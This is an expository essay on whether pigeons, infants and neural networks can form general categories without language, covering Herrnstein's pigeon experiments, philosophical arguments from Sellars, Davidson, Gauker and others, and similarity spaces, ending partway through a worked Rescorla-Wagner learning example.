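# Grouping by Shared Features Without Language in Animals, Infants and Neural Networks

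## What it means to group things by a shared feature

Categorisation means treating different things as the same. People call both a kitchen chair and an office chair chairs, though the two look quite different, and an animal that eats an unfamiliar berry has treated it as food. Lupyan (2026), in *Categorization*, distinguishes two uses of this ability: applying a learned response to a new object, and inferring what one cannot see, as when a person identifies something as an apple and expects it to bruise if dropped. People do much of their categorising with words, but pigeons, monkeys and infants who cannot yet speak also sort things, and psychologists have tested the limits of this ability since the 1960s. Researchers now put similar questions to artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal weights. They disagree about whether a sorter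 without words can have a general category, one that covers any number of particulars, or only a sense that some things resemble each other more than others.

The modern work began with a 1964 experiment in which Richard Herrnstein and his colleague Loveland showed pigeons over 1,200 colour slides. Each session included 40 slides with a person somewhere in the picture and 40 without. The people stood, sat or lay down, alone or in groups, clothed or nude. The pigeons sometimes got food for pecking at a slide with a person in it, but never for pecking at the others. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) later recalled that the birds learned the task "rapidly and well". The birds also pecked correctly at photographs they had never seen.

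Herrnstein and Loveland concluded that the pigeons already had a general concept of a human being before the experiment. Huber, in *Visual Categorization in Pigeons*, calls that conclusion premature because perceptual mechanisms alone may explain the result. Pictures of people share colours, outlines and textures, and a bird that has learned which of these go with food will peck at a new picture that contains enough of them. This is perceptual grouping, which means treating things alike because they look, sound or smell alike to the system. Conceptual generality requires the system to represent different particulars as members of one kind, in a form it can use beyond the appearances it learned from. A pigeon with a general category of humans could apply it beyond the photographs, for example to the voice of a person behind a door.

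Showing the birds new photographs is a transfer test, a test with instances the animal never saw in training. It rules out only that the birds had memorised every slide, so it doesn't settle which of these readings is right. Huber adds that when Greene repeated the experiment in 1983, irrelevant features of the background controlled part of the pecking. Whether the pigeons have a concept also depends on what one takes a concept to be. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, describe one camp of philosophers for whom concepts are mental representations and another for whom they are abilities, so that having the concept of a cat might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. On the abilities view, the pigeon's sorting would be part of the concept, with the inferences still missing, whereas on the representation view it is only evidence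 about the bird's mental representations. Whether either sort of concept requires language is a separate and longstanding dispute.

### Herrnstein's five levels

A pigeon that pecks a red key but not a green one is discriminating, or responding differently to different stimuli. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* (Pusch, Clark and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with generalisation, which is responding in the same way to several stimuli despite detectable differences between them. Categorisation requires both abilities, because the animal must respond alike to members of a category and differently to non-members, even when the instances are new.

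Recognising a relation differs from recognising a shared feature. A pair of identical cups need not share any colour, outline or texture with a pair of identical shoes. The pairs are alike because the two items in each pair match, so an animal that attends only to the features of single items has no basis for grouping the pairs together.

Herrnstein later ranked these abilities in *Levels of stimulus control* (1990), his survey of how animals categorise what they see. From lowest to highest, the levels are discrimination, rote categorisation, open-ended categorisation, concepts and abstract relations.

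The red and green keys are an example of plain discrimination. Lea and Wills (2008), in *Use of multiple dimensions in learned discriminations*, report that pigeons in their laboratory learn this kind of task almost perfectly in one or two sessions. Rote categorisation means memorising which items belong. *Exemplar View*, another part of Huber's review, describes how Vaughan and Greene divided 80 pictures of outdoor scenes into two arbitrary sets, so that no feature or rule separated them. The birds could succeed only by remembering each picture, and they did so with 80 pictures and then with 320. Such a large memory is a persistent problem for this research, because a bird that has memorised the pictures can appear to categorise them in any experiment that keeps reusing them. In open-ended categorisation, which the human slides required, the response extends to an unlimited number of new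 members.

The step Herrnstein calls concepts is harder to define because writers use the word differently. Huber matches it with the abstraction of a prototype, a central or average case that the learner derives from many instances. Pusch and colleagues reserve "concept" for groups whose members do not all share perceptual features but are linked in some other way, for example by signalling the same outcome. The functional category, as *Behavioral evidence for the use of functional categories* defines it, fits this second usage. Suppose a monkey has learned that pictures of a shoe, a leaf and a clock bring juice and that three other pictures do not. The experimenter then swaps which set brings juice, and does this several times. After one more swap, the monkey sees the shoe first and learns that its outcome has changed. If the monkey then changes its response to the leaf and the clock before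 learning their new outcomes, it is treating the three pictures as one group, although they do not look alike.

One abstract relation is whether a dot lies inside or outside a closed curve. In *Teaching pigeons an abstract relational rule*, Herrnstein, Vaughan and colleagues (1989) gave pigeons 80 drawings to sort by this relation, and after 49 sessions the birds had failed. The experimenters then coloured the inside of each curve bright red, later a darker red, and finally black to match the background. After this stepwise training, the pigeons could sort new drawings to a limited degree. Herrnstein concluded in 1990 that animals readily reach the level of concepts but only sometimes, and with difficulty, reach the level of abstract relations, where he saw the large gap between humans and other species.

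The ladder ranks performances, but one performance can have several causes. *Exemplar View* describes how transfer should differ depending on the cause. If an animal has stored whole pictures, small alterations should impair its response. If it has learned shared features, its response should follow those features. If it has grasped a relation such as symmetry, it should accept any symmetrical figure, even an unfamiliar one. Huber's group trained pigeons to sort chessboard patterns by symmetry, and some birds succeeded even with new patterns of the same type. But when the experimenters altered familiar symmetrical patterns to make them asymmetrical, the birds still treated them like the originals, so they had been judging resemblance rather than symmetry. The ladder is therefore useful as a set of distinctions, but where Herrnstein places animals on it depends on how strict a transfer test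 one requires.

*Concept Learning in Animals*, by Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues, sorts concepts by what their members share. Members of a perceptual concept look alike, members of an associative concept share a consequence, and members of a relational concept share a relation. Relations between relations are a further step. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* uses the same three types to assess neural networks.

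### Similarity without a boundary

In a passage that Zentall and colleagues quote, the philosopher W. V. Quine held that people and animals are born with a standard of similarity, an "innate spacing" of qualities. We can treat this spacing literally as distance in a similarity space, a map in which each thing is a point, and points lie closer together the more alike the things are to the system.

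Take cards that each carry one figure, and score each figure from 0 to 10 for size and for darkness. Three cards have small pale figures, at (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2). Three have large dark ones, at (8, 8), (8, 9) and (9, 8). The distance between two cards is the ordinary straight-line distance:

d = √((difference in size)² + (difference in darkness)²)

Cards in the same trio are at most about 1.4 apart. The closest two cards from different trios, (2, 2) and (8, 8), are √72, or about 8.5, apart, so the map contains two clusters.

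A new card at (5, 5) would lie about 4.2 from the nearest member of each cluster. It could be grouped with the small pale figures, with the large dark ones, or with neither. A border at size 4 puts it with the large figures, while a border at size 6 puts it with the small ones. Both borders separate the original six cards perfectly, and the positions of those cards give no reason to prefer one over the other.

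A rule that assigns each card to the cluster with the nearer centre produces a dividing line, but it leaves no card outside both clusters. A card at (1, 10), small and very dark, is more than 7 units from every other card mentioned so far except the one at (5, 5), yet the rule still assigns it to the large dark cluster. A bounded category has an inside and an outside, even if its border is vague, so someone or something has to add a cut-off to a similarity space to get one. When Herrnstein and colleagues wrote that some set of values on visual variables "marks off the region of acorns", they were claiming more than that acorns resemble one another. In *Transfer in Rule-Based Category Learning Depends on the Training Task*, the experimenters set the boundaries themselves. They built a continuous space of drawn feathers, which differed in the number and orientation of their branches, and defined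 four categories within it.

As a stimulus changes step by step, responses to it can change gradually or switch sharply. Lupyan cites pigeons that Guttman and Kalish had trained to peck at a green light; the birds pecked less and less as the colour moved away from the trained one. English speakers' answers switch sharply at one point in an artificial series of sounds running from /b/ to /p/, which varies the delay between the release of air and the vibration of the vocal cords. The task is partly responsible for this switch, since listeners tend to hear the sounds as more graded when they don't have to choose between two answers. A sharp choice between two response keys is therefore weak evidence that the chooser's own category has a sharp boundary.

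Being close on the map is also different from sharing a feature. If card A is at (2, 9), B at (2, 3) and C at (3, 4), then A and B have the same size but are 6 units apart, while B and C differ on both scores but are only 1.4 apart. Lea and Wills describe a task of this design, in which people pick the two items that go together. Young children, and adults under time pressure, tend to pair B with C. Psychologists have often taken pairing A with B as a sign that people are using a rule they could put into words. Lea and Wills dispute this because animals also often rely on a single dominant dimension, and their preliminary results with pigeons gave no sign of even a non-verbal rule. Sorting by one shared feature is therefore not enough to prove a general category. The distances can also change with context. Lupyan reports that people judge grey closer to white when they think of hair and closer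 to black when they think of clouds.

### Which systems lack language

Animals are the clearest case of grouping without language, apart from a few apes that researchers have taught to use symbols. Infants who have not yet said their first words are a less clear case, because they have been hearing speech for months. Neural networks need more care, because a network that produces no words can still get its categories from people who use language.

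In supervised training a person has attached a name to each photograph. The network gives an answer, and the training program adjusts its weights to bring the answer closer to the name. ImageNet, the best-known collection of such photographs, takes its categories from WordNet, a database of English words. If a network with this training groups beagles together, it has learned a division that English speakers had already made, and every correction during training pushed it towards that division. This is no evidence that the category can arise without words. (The pigeons' food raises a similar worry, since the experimenters handed it out according to the English phrase "human being present". The birds have no language, but rewarded sorting reveals less about the groups they would form unprompted.)

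Networks that learn from text don't show grouping without language, because the people who wrote the text already had the categories. Lupyan notes that large language models, which learn from almost nothing but language, reproduce many human effects, such as rating a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. The people who wrote the models' training text already had the category of birds. Networks that learn from photographs with captions likewise get categories from the people who wrote the captions.

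Self-supervised training uses no category names. The network learns from raw data by solving a task made from the data. One common version hides parts of a photograph and trains the network to fill them in. Another makes two altered copies of each photograph, by cropping or recolouring it, and trains the network to produce similar descriptions for the two copies and different ones for other photographs. No label marks two different dogs as belonging together, so if their descriptions end up similar, the similarity comes from the images and the design of the training. An engineer who recolours the copies, for example, has decided in advance that colour should matter little. Language models are also self-supervised, since they learn by predicting the next word, so a network counts as lacking language only if its training data contain no text or category names.

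### What a network contains and what it uses

An internal representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces inside a network, written as a list of numbers. If the list has 768 entries, each photograph becomes a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and the distance formula for the cards still applies, with 768 terms under the square root. As with the cards, photographs of dogs may cluster tightly in this space even if the network has no border separating them from other photographs.

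Researchers use decoding to find out what information a representation contains. They label each image's list of numbers with a category name, train a simple classifier to predict the name from the numbers, and test it on new images. If it succeeds, the information is present in the representation. On the six cards, the classifier would find a line between the small pale figures and the large dark ones, but the experimenter would have supplied the names and the classifier would have drawn the line. Researchers keep the classifier simple because the raw pixels of a photograph already contain the information needed to tell a dog from a cat, so a powerful enough classifier could do the categorising itself.

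A system can also contain information that it does not use. For example, a network might store a figure's size in one number and its darkness in another, but base its output on size alone. A classifier could decode the darkness without error, yet changing the darkness number would not change the output. Researchers can test whether information is used, and not merely present, through a causal intervention, in which they make such a change and check whether behaviour shifts as predicted.

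Pigeons may similarly leave useful information unused. Lea and Wills describe a 1993 experiment with seed-like drawings that varied in five features, each of which predicted food equally well. One of the five never came to control the birds' pecking, although pigeons learned to use it without particular difficulty when it was the only feature that predicted food.

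## Whether a general category requires language

The positions of the six cards did not determine where a category would end. The philosopher Christopher Gauker suspects that only words can give a category a lasting boundary. Others have argued, on different grounds, that a creature without language has no general thoughts at all. Opponents of these views reply that animals draw category boundaries without words, or that having a concept requires less than these arguments assume.

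### Sellars on awareness of kinds

Wilfrid Sellars (1956), in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, attacked an assumption he found in Locke, Berkeley and Hume. All three tried to explain how people think about broad kinds, such as colour in general, but not how people become aware of a fully specific kind, such as crimson. They assumed that anyone who has sensations of crimson is thereby aware of crimson as a kind that can recur.

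Suppose instead that a child learns to associate the word "red" with a class of things that resemble one another. If the child must first notice that the things resemble one another, or that they are red, then the child is already aware of something general, and the account assumes the ability it was supposed to explain. Sellars therefore held that the child forms the association without any such prior awareness. He called his view psychological nominalism, according to which all awareness of sorts, resemblances and facts "is a linguistic affair".

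Sellars's central claim was that no awareness of particulars, kinds or facts comes before a language or develops independently of one, though he refused simply to equate concepts with words. He warned against imagining a child who is learning to talk as someone like ourselves in a strange forest on a dark night, already able to dimly make out the kinds of things around it. He allowed that a child can have sensations of red before it can speak, so a pigeon that pecks at a red key is no counterexample. He also thought that a reliable response falls short of understanding even in a speaker, because someone who says "red" whenever a red thing comes into view still needs a great deal of other knowledge to know what redness is.

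The argument works against anyone who explains awareness of kinds by presupposing it. It is less clear that only learning a language could produce such awareness in a creature that starts without it. If a child can go from blind associations between words and things to an awareness of kinds, it is not obvious why a squirrel could not do the same from associations between the look of acorns and their taste. Sellars would presumably answer that words, unlike tastes, also have logical relations to one another. *The Nonlinguistic Mind* raises the problem of origins for the language-first views themselves, arguing that they cannot explain how anyone acquires concepts in the first place.

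### Davidson on belief and error

Donald Davidson reached a similar conclusion from an argument about belief. In *Rational Animals* (1982) he argued that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief. A woman who believes she has a coin in her pocket may be surprised to find the pocket empty. Davidson held that to be surprised she must be aware of a contrast between what she believed and what is the case, and so must have the idea that a belief can be wrong. He thought people get this idea from interpreting one another's speech, because an interpreter has to compare what a speaker holds true with a world they both share. A creature that never interprets speech would then have no concept of error and therefore no beliefs. If concepts are the parts of beliefs, it would have no concepts either. Davidson admitted that he did not know how to show that interpretation is the only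 source of the concept of error.

Newen and Bartels (2007), in *Animal minds and the possession of concepts*, reject an earlier step in Davidson's argument. They read him as claiming that a creature needs beliefs about beliefs before it can have any ordinary beliefs, which they consider unrealistic. They agree with him that a concept is something one can apply rightly or wrongly, but to capture this they borrow a more modest condition from the philosopher Colin Allen, that the animal must be able to detect some of its own mistakes in telling one kind of thing from another. A bird that picks up a pebble, drops it and then inspects the next few seeds more closely might meet this condition without having a concept of belief.

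Newen took the same approach to belief itself in later work with Tobias Starzak. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020) reports that their four criteria for animal belief begin with the flexible use of information about the world, and that they credit chimpanzees, scrub jays and crows, among others, with beliefs. Davidson could accept all the behaviour they describe and still deny that it amounts to belief, since he required that an animal understand error and they require only that it respond to error. Experiments can test whether an animal responds to error, but it's hard to see how an animal without language could show that it understands error.

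### Gauker on similarity and borders

Gauker, who studied with Sellars and Davidson, makes an argument more relevant to sorting experiments. Psychologists often describe word learning as connecting a sound to a concept the child already has. In *On the Evidence for Prelinguistic Concepts*, Gauker (2005) asks what evidence there is that children have concepts before they have words. His answer depends on two definitions.

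A basic conceptual thought represents a particular thing as belonging to a kind, as in the thought that this is a chair, or represents several things as standing in some relation. The kind must be bounded, so a person who can think of one thing as a chair can also think of a table as not a chair. Other thoughts count as conceptual because they are linked by inference to basic ones. For example, the thought that some dogs are vicious is linked to the thoughts that this is a dog and that this is vicious.

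A similarity judgment, by contrast, represents a relation among three things, in which x is more like y than like z. Gauker concedes that the word "judgment" is misleading, because he means something that a creature can perceive or imagine without putting it into words. For example, people can see a well-known drawing as either a duck or a rabbit. Gauker suggests that those who see it as a duck may only be comparing it with remembered images of ducks and rabbits, and seeing it as more like the ducks, rather than applying their concept of a duck.

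The obvious objection is that x can be more like y than like z only if x and y share a property that z lacks, so similarity judgments would depend on concepts after all. Gauker replies with three drawn figures, of which a looks more like b than like c. If readers saw this by noticing a property that a and b share, it should be obvious whether a fourth figure, d, has that property too, and he thinks it is not. The shared property can't simply be a lack of curves, because figures without curves can look far less like a than c does. For example, if a were a square and c a square with rounded corners, a long zigzag would have no curves but would look much less like a than c does.

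This argument relies on what readers find obvious, but a visual system might well use a definite property that its owner cannot name. The cards support the same conclusion without relying on introspection, since two cards that shared neither score were closer together than two of the same size. A system that only measured distances would therefore represent one card as more like a second than a third without assigning any of them to a kind. Gauker's distinction is therefore coherent, and experiments are needed to find out whether a given animal or infant does more than represent such similarities. He believes that looking-time experiments, which infer what infants group together from how long they look at a new picture, give no evidence that infants do.

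Gauker then asks when a mind would need to draw a border in its similarity space. A squirrel has to distinguish a branch that is just close enough to jump to from one that is slightly too far. A hungry baby has to decide when it has waited long enough. These borders move, since the squirrel can jump farther when it is rested and the baby can wait longer when it has recently eaten. By contrast, people who ask for a chair may have to decide whether the thing they have in mind is a chair or a stool, and they need their listener to draw the line in roughly the same place. Gauker suggests that perhaps only the use of words requires more or less permanent borders. This leads him to what he calls a radical hypothesis: "Acquiring a concept is the very same thing as learning a word." He offers it for experimenters to try to refute.

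Gauker's 2011 book *Words and Images* proposes that a speaker decides whether to apply a word by what he calls the Betweenness Rule, which Briscoe (2014) explains in a review. Suppose, to simplify, that animals differ along one dimension, scored from 0 to 10. A child has heard "That's a dog" said of animals at 2 and 4, and "That's not a dog" said of animals at 7 and 9. Under the rule, the child will be disposed to call a new animal a dog if it lies between its two nearest neighbours among the dogs and does not lie between its two nearest neighbours among the others. An animal at 3 qualifies, but animals at 5.5 and 8 don't. The labelled examples thus bound a region, which distances alone did not do for the cards.

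However, the labels in this arithmetic need not be words. Food could mark the two sets just as well, as it did for Herrnstein's pigeons. Gauker's case therefore rests on his claim that a border that depends on food will shift with the animal's appetite, while a shared word will keep it stable. Briscoe adds that Gauker does not explain how a young child learns to connect an utterance with the object it is about, and that Gauker admits he has no empirical evidence that people learn words in this way.

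### Borders without words

Briscoe finds it implausible that only words give a mind reason to draw stable borders, and he offers two animal cases. Whether a squirrel eats or stores something may depend on how far it lies from the squirrel's stored image of an acorn in the squirrel's similarity space. Whether a bowerbird performs its courtship dance may depend on how closely another bird resembles a female of its species. Both animals need a border that corresponds to a real kind of thing in their surroundings. For example, a squirrel that stores pebbles will starve. Briscoe concedes that these cases do not demonstrate full concepts. He takes them only as a reason to think that borders sensitive to kinds may exist before there are words to mark them.

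Gauker could reply that a hungry squirrel eats more things than a full one, and that a bowerbird dances only in the breeding season. But an animal's needs may change either how readily it acts on acorns or which objects it treats as acorns, and only the second would make the category's border unstable. An experimenter could tell the two apart by offering hungry and well-fed squirrels objects that resemble acorns to varying degrees. If the well-fed squirrels take fewer objects but stop at the same degree of resemblance, the border has not moved. Briscoe does not report such an experiment, so his cases show what a stable border without words would look like, but not whether animals have one.

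Briscoe's other objection concerns Gauker's account of individuals. Gauker allows that a creature without language can recognise a particular dog from different angles and in different postures by means of a linked set of remembered and imagined views, but he denies that such a set could represent dogs in general. Briscoe calls this restriction ad hoc because Gauker gives no argument for it. The objection has some force, because views of a single dog running, sleeping or facing away also differ a good deal. However, a creature can follow an individual, unlike a kind, through space as its appearance changes.

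In *Comments on Gauker's Word and Image*, Matthen argues that perception already contains some concepts. Colours form a three-dimensional space of hue, saturation and brightness, and green occupies a roughly convex region of it, so any shade between two greens is also green. Matthen sees no reason to deny that this region is a concept, and he thinks the English word "green" corresponds to it quite closely. His argument is strongest for qualities with a standard appearance. A separate empirical question is whether people with no word for green, and infants with no words at all, divide colours in the same way.

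Matthen also explains how a particular image could stand for a whole class. He supposes that his dog Beethoven wanted food and may have pictured lamb spread evenly in his bowl, though beef piled up on the left would have satisfied him just as well. Matthen argues that because the dog was indifferent to these details, his image represented food in general. Gauker objects that such accounts do not explain which details the mind should ignore, or why it should look for what Peter, James, Mary and Jane have in common when it could look for what only three of them share. Matthen replies that he doesn't know, and that this is a matter for psychology. His example is also weak in a way that Gauker could exploit, because the range of things that will satisfy a dog presumably changes with its hunger.

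Both Briscoe and Matthen work with similarity spaces and images, as Gauker does. Weiskopf (2015), in *Words, Images and Concepts*, rejects the choice between images and words. He argues that images alone cannot explain some of what animals do, and that human thought, particularly reasoning about causes, requires abstract representations that are neither pictures nor sentences of a public language. Conceptual thought would then have its own inner code, in which an animal could have one symbol for acorns. That symbol might be linked to their look, smell and taste without resembling any of them. If Weiskopf is right, a creature without words could have general categories even if Gauker is right that no image can be general. But the argument is an inference to the best explanation of what animals and people can do, so its strength depends on the evidence that images cannot explain the same abilities.

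### Recombination and freedom from the stimulus

Some philosophers set the requirements for concepts without mentioning language. Gareth Evans stated the best-known requirement in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), where he called it the generality constraint. Let *a* and *b* be individuals and *F* and *G* properties. Anyone who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* must also be able to think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*:

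*Fa*, *Gb* → *Ga*, *Fb*

A creature that can think of its mother as asleep and of a rival as angry should thus be able to think of its mother as angry and of the rival as asleep. With ten individuals and ten properties, 20 concepts yield 100 possible thoughts. If a creature instead had a separate, unstructured state for each situation it had met, its states for "mother angry" and "rival angry" would share no element, so it would have no general representation of anger. Evans added that the property has to be of a suitable sort for the individual. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp, who developed his idea, dropped that restriction.

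Camp presents her account of concepts in *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), and Quilty-Dunn describes and opposes it in *Concepts and predication from perception to cognition* (2020). For Camp, concepts are abilities, and we should identify them by the jobs we expect concepts to do. A thinker must be able to recombine concepts actively, whether or not the things they represent are present, rather than only when its surroundings trigger each combination. Camp calls creatures that cannot do this "passive reactors, at the mercy of their environments". An animal that represents snakes only while looking at one would have no concept of a snake, however accurately it sorted snakes from sticks.

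Newen and Bartels require less freedom than this. They respond to the argument that nobody can tell whether an animal has a concept or has merely learned to produce a certain response to a certain range of stimuli. If the same stimulus always produces the same response, no concept is needed to explain it. Newen and Bartels therefore set four conditions, which they explain with the concept of red:

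- The animal represents redness in a stable way across a range of objects.
- It can also represent other properties of the same object, such as its shape.
- It can pick out the redness even when nothing about the redness itself draws its attention.
- It represents red as belonging with other colours, in a small network of related concepts.

Their main evidence is Alex, a grey parrot that the psychologist Irene Pepperberg trained to answer questions in English. Alex sorted objects by colour, shape and material with about 85 per cent success. Shown a round green object, he could reply "green" to "What color?" and "round" to "What shape?". His answers changed while the object stayed the same, so its appearance alone could not have determined them. *Conceptuality as a demarcation criterion for knowledge-that versus knowledge-how* sets a stricter requirement, because an extra cue, such as the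 question, can also merely switch an animal between two habits. On this account, the cue is evidence of a concept only if it stands for a category, such as colour, by which the animal classifies what it perceives.

Newen and Bartels conclude that grey parrots and apes use conceptual representations, a level between simple responses and full propositional thought. They hold that only the propositional level requires strong independence from the stimulus. However, the parrot Alex is hard to use as evidence about whether concepts require language, because he had learned spoken labels for colours and shapes. Gauker could say that Alex acquired concepts exactly insofar as he learned to use words. The four conditions do not mention language, and an experimenter could test them in another species by replacing the spoken question with, say, a background pattern that indicates whether colour or shape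 matters on a given trial.

Quilty-Dunn denies that any such ability is part of having a concept. He holds that a concept is a symbol stored in the mind, and that any creature that stores the symbol has the concept. On this view, people can draw inferences about dogs because they have a symbol for dogs and processes that operate on it. The symbol explains the ability, so defining the symbol by the ability would be circular.

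Quilty-Dunn bases his argument against Camp on her own concession that a psychological trauma or a strange chemical reaction might stop people from recombining their concepts without depriving them of the concepts. He asks why the normal design of a mind could not have the same effect. A thinker with very little working memory might run out of memory every time it tried to apply the complex concept of a horse smaller than the largest Clydesdale on Earth to a particular horse. Quilty-Dunn says that this thinker has the concept and lacks only the memory to use it. A whole species might be in a similar position, able to apply a concept to things in view but unable to hold the concept in mind when those things are gone. He argues that if a memory chip would let these animals use the concept freely, they had the concept before they got the chip.

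A defender of Camp could reply that they had a state that could become a concept under better conditions. Quilty-Dunn considers a compromise of this kind, in which a creature has a concept if one of its states could support recombination and inference in the right surroundings. He points out that the compromise gives up the main attraction of defining concepts by abilities, which is that we can test for them.

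Quilty-Dunn's own test is based on the format of a representation. In a picture of a fish, the same patch of ink represents the individual fish, its shape and its colour. In the sentence "This is a fish", one word picks out the individual and another says what kind of thing it is. Quilty-Dunn thinks that the representations people use to track objects visually have separate parts, like the sentence. In one experiment he cites, adults who had briefly seen the word "hammer" on an object were then better at recognising a picture of a hammer on the same object. In another, a picture of a hammer helped adults recognise the sound of a hammer coming from the object's location. The word "hammer" gave no such advantage for the associated word "nail", which suggests that the representation of the object included a marker for its kind and that the effect was not simply due to association.

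These adults all knew the word "hammer", so the experiments cannot show that such markers exist without language. Quilty-Dunn therefore also uses evidence from infants and animals, including a reasoning task by Mody and Carey (2016). The experimenters hide one sticker in cup A or cup B, and another in cup C or cup D, and then show the child that A is empty. A child who reasons "A or B, not A, therefore B" should choose B. A child who only crosses off A has no reason to prefer B to C or D. Children began to pass at about three, and a grey parrot named Griffin later passed too. Quilty-Dunn infers that creatures can track objects with sentence-like representations years before they can reason with them, and that the reasoning does not depend on language. Unlike him, the experimenters who tested Griffin deny that the parrot's representations were propositional, so the task is better evidence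 for inference without language than for sentence-like concepts without it.

### Five tests of conceptual generality

These accounts differ on what concepts are, but they suggest five things to look for in an animal, an infant or a neural network.

1. **Transfer to new instances.** The system correctly sorts instances that it never met in training, though perceptual grouping may still explain its success.
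2. **A border that holds when needs change.** The system accepts and rejects the same items when it is hungry and when it is full, even if it responds more weakly in one state. A network has no hunger, so the nearest equivalent is to change its task or what counts as success and check whether the border moves.
3. **Membership despite differing appearance.** The system groups items whose look, sound or smell gives it no basis for doing so, such as a photograph of a dog and a recording of a bark. An experimenter also has to exclude the possibility that the system linked each pair of items separately.
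4. **Recombination.** The system applies a category or property in combinations that it has never met. If it has learned that one individual is angry and another asleep, it can represent the reverse.
5. **Use when the stimulus is absent.** The category guides what the system does when no member is there to trigger it, for example in a search for something out of sight. In a network, the representation would have to do its work without an image of a member as input.

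Matthen comes closest to accepting the first test as sufficient, but only for categories with a characteristic look, such as green. Gauker would expect similarity without borders to be enough for success on new instances. He would find the second test hardest to dismiss, because a border that does not vary with the animal's current state is part of his own account of concepts. An animal without language that passed it would refute his suggestion that only words require such borders. Briscoe would welcome that result but would not take it as proof of a full concept.

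None of these philosophers considers the third test sufficient. Quilty-Dunn would count a success as good evidence, because he regards independence from particular appearances and particular senses as characteristic of concepts. Evans proposed recombination as a requirement for thought, which leaves open what else a thinker needs. Camp would accept the fourth and fifth tests only together, and only if the system produces the combinations itself. Newen and Bartels would not insist on the fifth test. They would accept stable transfer in an animal that can also switch between properties of the same object and treats each property as belonging to a dimension such as colour or shape. Weiskopf's case depends partly on causal reasoning, which none of the five tests measures directly.

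Sellars and Davidson would not accept even all five tests together as evidence that a creature without language has a general category. In Davidson's view, an animal could pass them all and still have no idea that it might be mistaken. In Quilty-Dunn's view, by contrast, a creature could fail every test and still have the concept stored. A failure could therefore mean that the system lacks the category or that it lacks something else, such as enough memory or attention. To conclude that the category is missing, an experimenter has to show that the system had enough of both.

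## Animals trained to sort pictures

Herrnstein and Loveland's pigeons passed the first of the five tests in 1964, when they pecked correctly at new photographs of people. Later experimenters tested other categories and tried to separate what the birds had memorised from what they could apply to new pictures. Their results led to a simple account in which a bird sorts pictures by learning which details go with food.

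### Trees, water and one woman

In *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) trained 11 birds. Four got food for pecking at pictures that showed a tree or any part of one, three for pictures with water, and four for pictures of one woman, photographed from time to time over about a year. Each experiment used between 1,600 and 1,840 photographs, half with the object and half without. Many were hard to classify. The water ranged from an aerial view of the Atlantic to small puddles, and the pictures without trees included a stalk of celery and a vine on a wall.

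After about 75 daily sessions, the experimenters ran ten sessions in which every picture was new. They scored each bird by how often it pecked faster at a randomly chosen picture with the object than at one without it. A bird that could not tell the two kinds of picture apart would score 50 per cent. The pigeons averaged about 85 per cent for trees and 79 per cent for both water and the woman. These scores were no worse than those from sessions that mixed old and new pictures.

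The birds might still have been responding to some stray cue, such as a noise from the equipment. To check this, the experimenters chose 80 new pictures that they found easy and 80 that they found hard. On the hard set, nine of the 11 birds fell close to chance. The pigeons were therefore using visual cues that at least roughly matched what people look for.

The pigeons had never met the woman, and they could see trees only in the distance from their loft. Herrnstein and colleagues concluded that pigeons are born with a tendency to infer some categories rather than others from the same examples. Something has to narrow the choice, because any set of examples fits countless categories, just as many different borders would separate the six cards. But they admitted that a genetic explanation leaves the problem unsolved, because nobody had explained how a photograph of a tree triggers the right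 tendency.

### Memory and resemblance

In 1988, Bhatt, Wasserman and colleagues measured how much remembering particular pictures helps pigeons sort them. The birds had to peck one of four keys when they saw a cat, a flower, a car or a chair, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. On odd-numbered days they saw the same ten pictures of each category, and on even-numbered days they saw ten new ones. Accuracy rose from 29 to 85 per cent on the repeated pictures and from 26 to 66 per cent on the new ones, according to Soto and Wasserman's *Error-Driven Learning in Visual Categorization and Object Recognition* (2010). The birds could not have sorted the new pictures this well by memorising alone, but familiarity with particular pictures added about 19 points to their accuracy.

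As a second check, Wasserman and colleagues trained one group of pigeons with 20 pictures from each of the four categories. For another group they shuffled the same 80 pictures, so that each key went with five cats, five flowers, five cars and five chairs. The pigeons reached almost 80 per cent correct with the real categories and only about 40 per cent with the shuffled sets. If they had only memorised which key went with which picture, both versions would have been equally hard. Pigeons can memorise arbitrary pictures, but they learn much faster when the pictures that go together look alike.

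In both experiments the food still followed English category names. *Mechanisms of object recognition* (Soto and Wasserman, 2014) describes a task in which knowing the category was not enough to choose the right key. The experimenters split each category in two, so that one key was correct for ten cats and another for ten other cats. Each session included two categories and therefore four keys. A pigeon that could only tell cats from cars would be right half the time, and to do better it had to learn individual pictures. The birds eventually got about 70 per cent right. When they made a mistake, they increasingly chose the other key for the same category, up to about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. They learned to tell cats from cars before they learned to tell one cat from another.

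In a single-key version of the experiment, pecking at some pictures in a category never brought food, yet early in training the pigeons pecked at them as much as at the rewarded ones. This partly answers the concern that pigeons group pictures only because experimenters reward them for it. The grouping is still perceptual, though, because pigeons group cats with cats based on how alike they look.

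### Learning from shared elements

Herrnstein and colleagues rejected the idea that all pictures of trees have elements in common. Their pigeons accepted trees that were not green, leafy or branching, and rejected celery, which is green and leafy. After looking through hundreds of pictures, the experimenters could not even start a list of common elements.

However, an explanation by shared elements does not need an element that every tree has. In Soto and Wasserman's 2010 model, each picture activates a bundle of elements. A few of these occur in many members of the category, while many more occur in only one or a few pictures. Each element has a weight, and the bird's prediction of food is the sum of the weights of all the elements in the picture. After each picture, the weight of every element in it changes by this amount:

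change in weight = learning rate × (reward − summed prediction)

The rule comes from a theory of conditioning that Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972. The part in brackets is the prediction error. If the bird already expects the food it gets, the error is zero and the bird learns nothing.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.25, the reward is 1 and all weights start at zero. A pigeon sees three pictures of trees, each followed by food. Each picture has one element that all three share and one that only it has.

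| Picture | Prediction before the food | Change in each weight | Shared element afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.25 × 0.56 ≈ 0.14 | 0.58 |

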